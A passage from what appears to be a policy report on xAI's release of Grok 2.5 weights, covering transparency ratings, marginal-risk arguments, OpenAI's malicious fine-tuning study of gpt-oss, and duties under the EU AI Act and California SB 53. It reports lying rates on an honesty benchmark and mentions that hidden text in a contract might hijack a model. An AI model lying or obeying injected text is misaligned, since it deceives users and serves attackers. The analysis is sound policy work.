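| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 46% or 49%, depending on mode | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | Regraded so that obvious role-play is not a lie |

The regrading is sensible, since a model playing a zoo's marketer may not be trying to deceive anyone. But much of the fall from 49% to 1.9% could come from the new grading rather than from more honest models. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on the regraded test, so by that measure Grok 4.6 was slightly worse than the model it replaced.

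xAI has also published the system prompts for its consumer products on the code-sharing site GitHub. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 and Grok 4 showed related problems, the company changed its prompts and posted details there. This lets outsiders see some of the instructions behind Grok's behaviour. A firm running Grok 2.5 could even borrow the safety instructions, though xAI wrote them for newer models and has not shown that they work on this one.

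### Outside ratings

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers' disclosures on 100 yes-or-no items, worth one point each. In the December 2025 edition, xAI scored 14, tied for the lowest score. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* shows that the company received no points on the 20 items about training data, such as where the data came from and how xAI filtered it. xAI earned a point for disclosing that it owns the cluster it trains on, but none for the amount of computing, because its launch post said only that Grok 3 had used ten times as much as earlier leading models.

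As that example suggests, the assessment drew on evidence about Grok 3, a closed model. The score of 14 is therefore not a rating of the Grok 2.5 release, although the gaps in training data are much the same. The assessment also predates xAI's data disclosure of 30 December and all of its 2026 model cards, so a new one might give a somewhat higher score.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies on their safety practices and openness. According to Nolan, its summer 2025 index found that no major AI company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced models. The index concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, but that they and xAI still lacked robust strategies for assessing and controlling risk.

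## Does the missing documentation matter for models this old?

### What critics said about the released weights

Most published criticism of the Grok 2.5 release did not concern safety testing. Ha (2025), in *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*, quoted the engineer Tim Kellogg, who called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms", and then discussed the hosted chatbot's controversies that year. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* came closer by linking the release to worries about misuse, bias and liability, but it traced those worries to the licence and to hateful output from earlier versions of Grok.

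The closest thing to a direct complaint is the European Open Source AI Index's entry on the sparse model card, but its reviewers were assessing openness, not safety.

In July 2025, Nolan criticised xAI in Fortune for releasing Grok 4 "and previous versions of the model, without publicly disclosed safety testing". That wording is broad enough to include Grok-1, whose weights were already public, but the article was about the hosted chatbot and appeared five weeks before xAI released the Grok 2.5 weights.

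No known critic objected specifically to the missing safety tests for Grok 2.5, though someone may have done so on X or in a forum. So it is an inference that the bare README fits the same pattern as the launch of Grok 4 without a system card. The inference is reasonable, since xAI made both decisions within about two months. But the researchers who called xAI reckless in July were talking about a new model that xAI presented as one of the best in the world, and they might not have said the same about year-old weights.

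### The case that it matters little

xAI's best defence is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a criminal wants help writing malware and Grok-1 can provide some. If the criminal could already download another model that helps just as much, xAI has not made the crime any easier.

For Grok-1 there are numbers to support this. The Vector Institute compared it with open models that were already available, using three subjects from the MMLU benchmark:

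| Model | Parameters | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |

The last two subjects have only 100 questions each, so Mixtral's leads of five and seven questions could be luck. Even so, Mixtral roughly matched a model almost seven times its size. The team called Grok-1's results "underwhelming" for a model that needed so much hardware. Grok-1 also produced slightly less toxic text than Mixtral. Publishing a raw base model was not unusual either. Llama 2, Mixtral and the older BLOOM were available in that form, so people who wanted a model without refusal training already had several options.

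The evidence on Grok 2.5 is less direct because no known test compares it side by side with the leading open models of August 2025. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, allows a rough comparison. The research group Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations for Grok-2 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024. A model trained with somewhat more compute had therefore been available to download for more than a year before xAI released Grok 2.5. During that time, developers had also learned to train better models with the same amount of compute. The how-to site All Things How judged that Grok 2.5 was no longer state of the art among open models and that newer, smaller ones might be more practical.

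The cost of hardware strengthens this argument but would not be enough by itself, because anyone can rent the necessary processors by the hour. A better argument is that someone who could afford to run Grok 2.5 could have run a more capable model on the same machines.

This is a good defence, and it is probably right about catastrophic misuse. Neither release is likely to have given a would-be terrorist much that was not already available.

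### How OpenAI tested the same argument

xAI didn't publish any evidence for that conclusion, however, and outsiders can support it only indirectly. A model's mathematics scores are weak evidence about its knowledge of viruses. Two models with equal compute might differ a great deal on that subject if one developer had removed virology papers from the training data and the other had not. To show that a release adds little risk, a developer has to test the model for dangerous capabilities and compare it with what people can already download.

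On 5 August 2025, 18 days before the Grok 2.5 weights were up, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, with a model card and a separate study of the worst that someone might do with them. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the position of a well-equipped attacker and trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

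Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered models with open and closed ones. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level OpenAI calls "High" in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capabilities slightly, but it did not substantially advance what was available. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

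OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached "High" even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests, which gives the marginal-risk argument measured support.

The study is limited because OpenAI ran it on its own product, which it wanted to release, and because the malicious training covered only two fields. Comparing a model with other open models can also hide cumulative increases, whichever developer does it. If five companies in turn each release a model that scores four points higher on a biology test than the best open model before it, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the best open-model score by 20 points. It helps to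 compare models with a fixed standard as well, as OpenAI did with its "High" level.

It would be unfair to expect an equally thorough study of Grok 2.5. OpenAI was releasing new models that were close to the best open ones, so it could not point to a clearly stronger model that people already had, and it had no record of how the public used them. xAI had already offered Grok 2.5 to the public for a year before releasing the weights, and by then stronger open models were available.

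A proportionate test would have been much smaller. xAI could have run its Grok 4 tests on Grok 2.5 and one or two popular open models, then compared the scores. If Grok 2.5 had scored the same or lower, xAI would have had a good reason to stop there.

### Which criticisms survive

On present evidence, the defence rebuts the claim that xAI made dangerous capabilities public by releasing these models. It does not address the narrower complaint that xAI left others to guess at a risk it could have measured.

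The marginal-risk argument is about attackers, so it barely affects ordinary users' need for documentation. A law firm that uses Grok 2.5 to summarise contracts needs to know that text hidden in a contract might hijack the model, whether or not a criminal could have downloaded a better one. xAI reported this weakness for "previous generations of Grok" in the Grok 4 card. Such information is more useful for older models because they tend to have more of these weaknesses.

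Probably few firms are in this position, because Grok 2.5 is expensive to run, its licence is restrictive and better models are free. The total harm from leaving out the information may therefore be small, but including it would have taken little work, since xAI had already written the warning.

The remaining worry is that if xAI gets used to publishing weights without safety results while its models are too weak to matter much, it may do the same with a stronger one. That would be more serious because, as Bengio and Hadfield-Menell point out, the spread of open weights is irreversible. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* recommends deciding how openly to release a model based on demonstrated safety and context instead of precedent. Under such a tiered system, Grok 2.5 might well have qualified for light requirements, but someone would first have had to show that it belonged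 in the lowest tier.

Two releases are not much evidence that xAI habitually omits safety documentation, and its conduct with its closed models suggests otherwise. xAI evaluated the safety of Grok 4.20 throughout training, both as a single agent and as several agents working together, and generally reported results for the version it deployed. It never told users of Grok 2.5 whether even the capability scores came from the version they received. But xAI has released no weights since it began publishing model cards regularly, so nobody knows whether it would do the same for open models. Releasing Grok 3's weights would be the first real test. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2.

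### Duties under the EU AI Act

The law might require xAI to document Grok 3. The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as one if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

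| Model | First launched | Estimated training compute | Relative to EU systemic-risk threshold | Relative to California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3 times | 0.3 times |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 times | 4.6 times |

Epoch AI based these estimates on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more to move either model across a threshold.

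The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to firms that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

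A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that it accepts arguments that a model does not match the most advanced models, and it expects the standard those models set to rise over time. xAI would have a strong case for Grok 2.5 and perhaps a fair one for Grok 3. It could not cite its safeguards, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for an exception.

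Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but Grok 2.5 almost certainly doesn't qualify. The Commission rules out licences that restrict commercial use. It allows proportionate restrictions for safety, but xAI's ban on training other models mainly protects xAI from competition. To qualify, a developer must also publish information on the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and xAI published almost none of this in its README or elsewhere. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a better licence alone would not secure it for Grok 3.

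It is harder to say when these duties begin for old models. They took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks before xAI published the Grok 2.5 weights, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, which enters the market when it first becomes available there. If Europeans could already use Grok 2 and Grok 3 through xAI's own services before August 2025, the later deadline probably applies to both. The guidelines also list a first upload to a public repository as a way of entering the market, which might support the 2025 date. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

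xAI has accepted part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies a simple way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It did not sign the chapters on copyright and transparency, the second of which includes a ready-made form for documenting a model. It still has the underlying duties and must show that it meets them in some other way.

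Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that amendments had postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for those whose models posed systemic risk. The office also opened a channel for firms that build on a model to report problems.

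Even if xAI complied fully, the public might not get a safety report. Only the summary of training data has to be public. The technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request, and the information on limitations goes to firms that build on the model. But because anyone can download the weights, xAI cannot know who all those firms are, so the practical way to inform them would be to publish the information next to the weights.

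### California's SB 53

Grok 2.5 falls below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 does not require a report on it. Grok 3 is well above the threshold and was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass it.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the National Law Review, a company that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a "new or substantially modified" one. Grok 3 has been in use since February 2025, so on the most natural reading, xAI could publish the weights unchanged without a report. Someone could argue that publishing the weights amounts to deploying a new model, since outsiders have never had them, but the wording offers little support for that argument. A developer might therefore have to publish a report when it substantially retrains a model on its own servers, but not when it permanently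 gives away an old one.

The law's rule on safety frameworks may matter more. It requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, to publish a framework and, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, comply with it. SpaceX's revenue puts xAI's successor far above that limit. The successor's June 2026 framework requires evaluation before a model is released for public use. If that includes releasing weights, the company would be legally required to evaluate Grok 3 first, though not clearly to publish the results.

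The law also specifies what these frameworks must cover. Mayer Brown (2025) lists, among other requirements, how a company judges its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model and how it uses outside assessors. The list's mention of weights concerns the security of "unreleased" ones.

California may soon ask for more. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies and "kill switches" for shutting models down, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards on 18 November. Moses writes that no rule yet requires frontier models to meet a safety standard before release, and that the federal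 government, which already has a task force targeting California's AI laws, would probably oppose one. No developer could meet a kill-switch requirement for weights that people have already downloaded.
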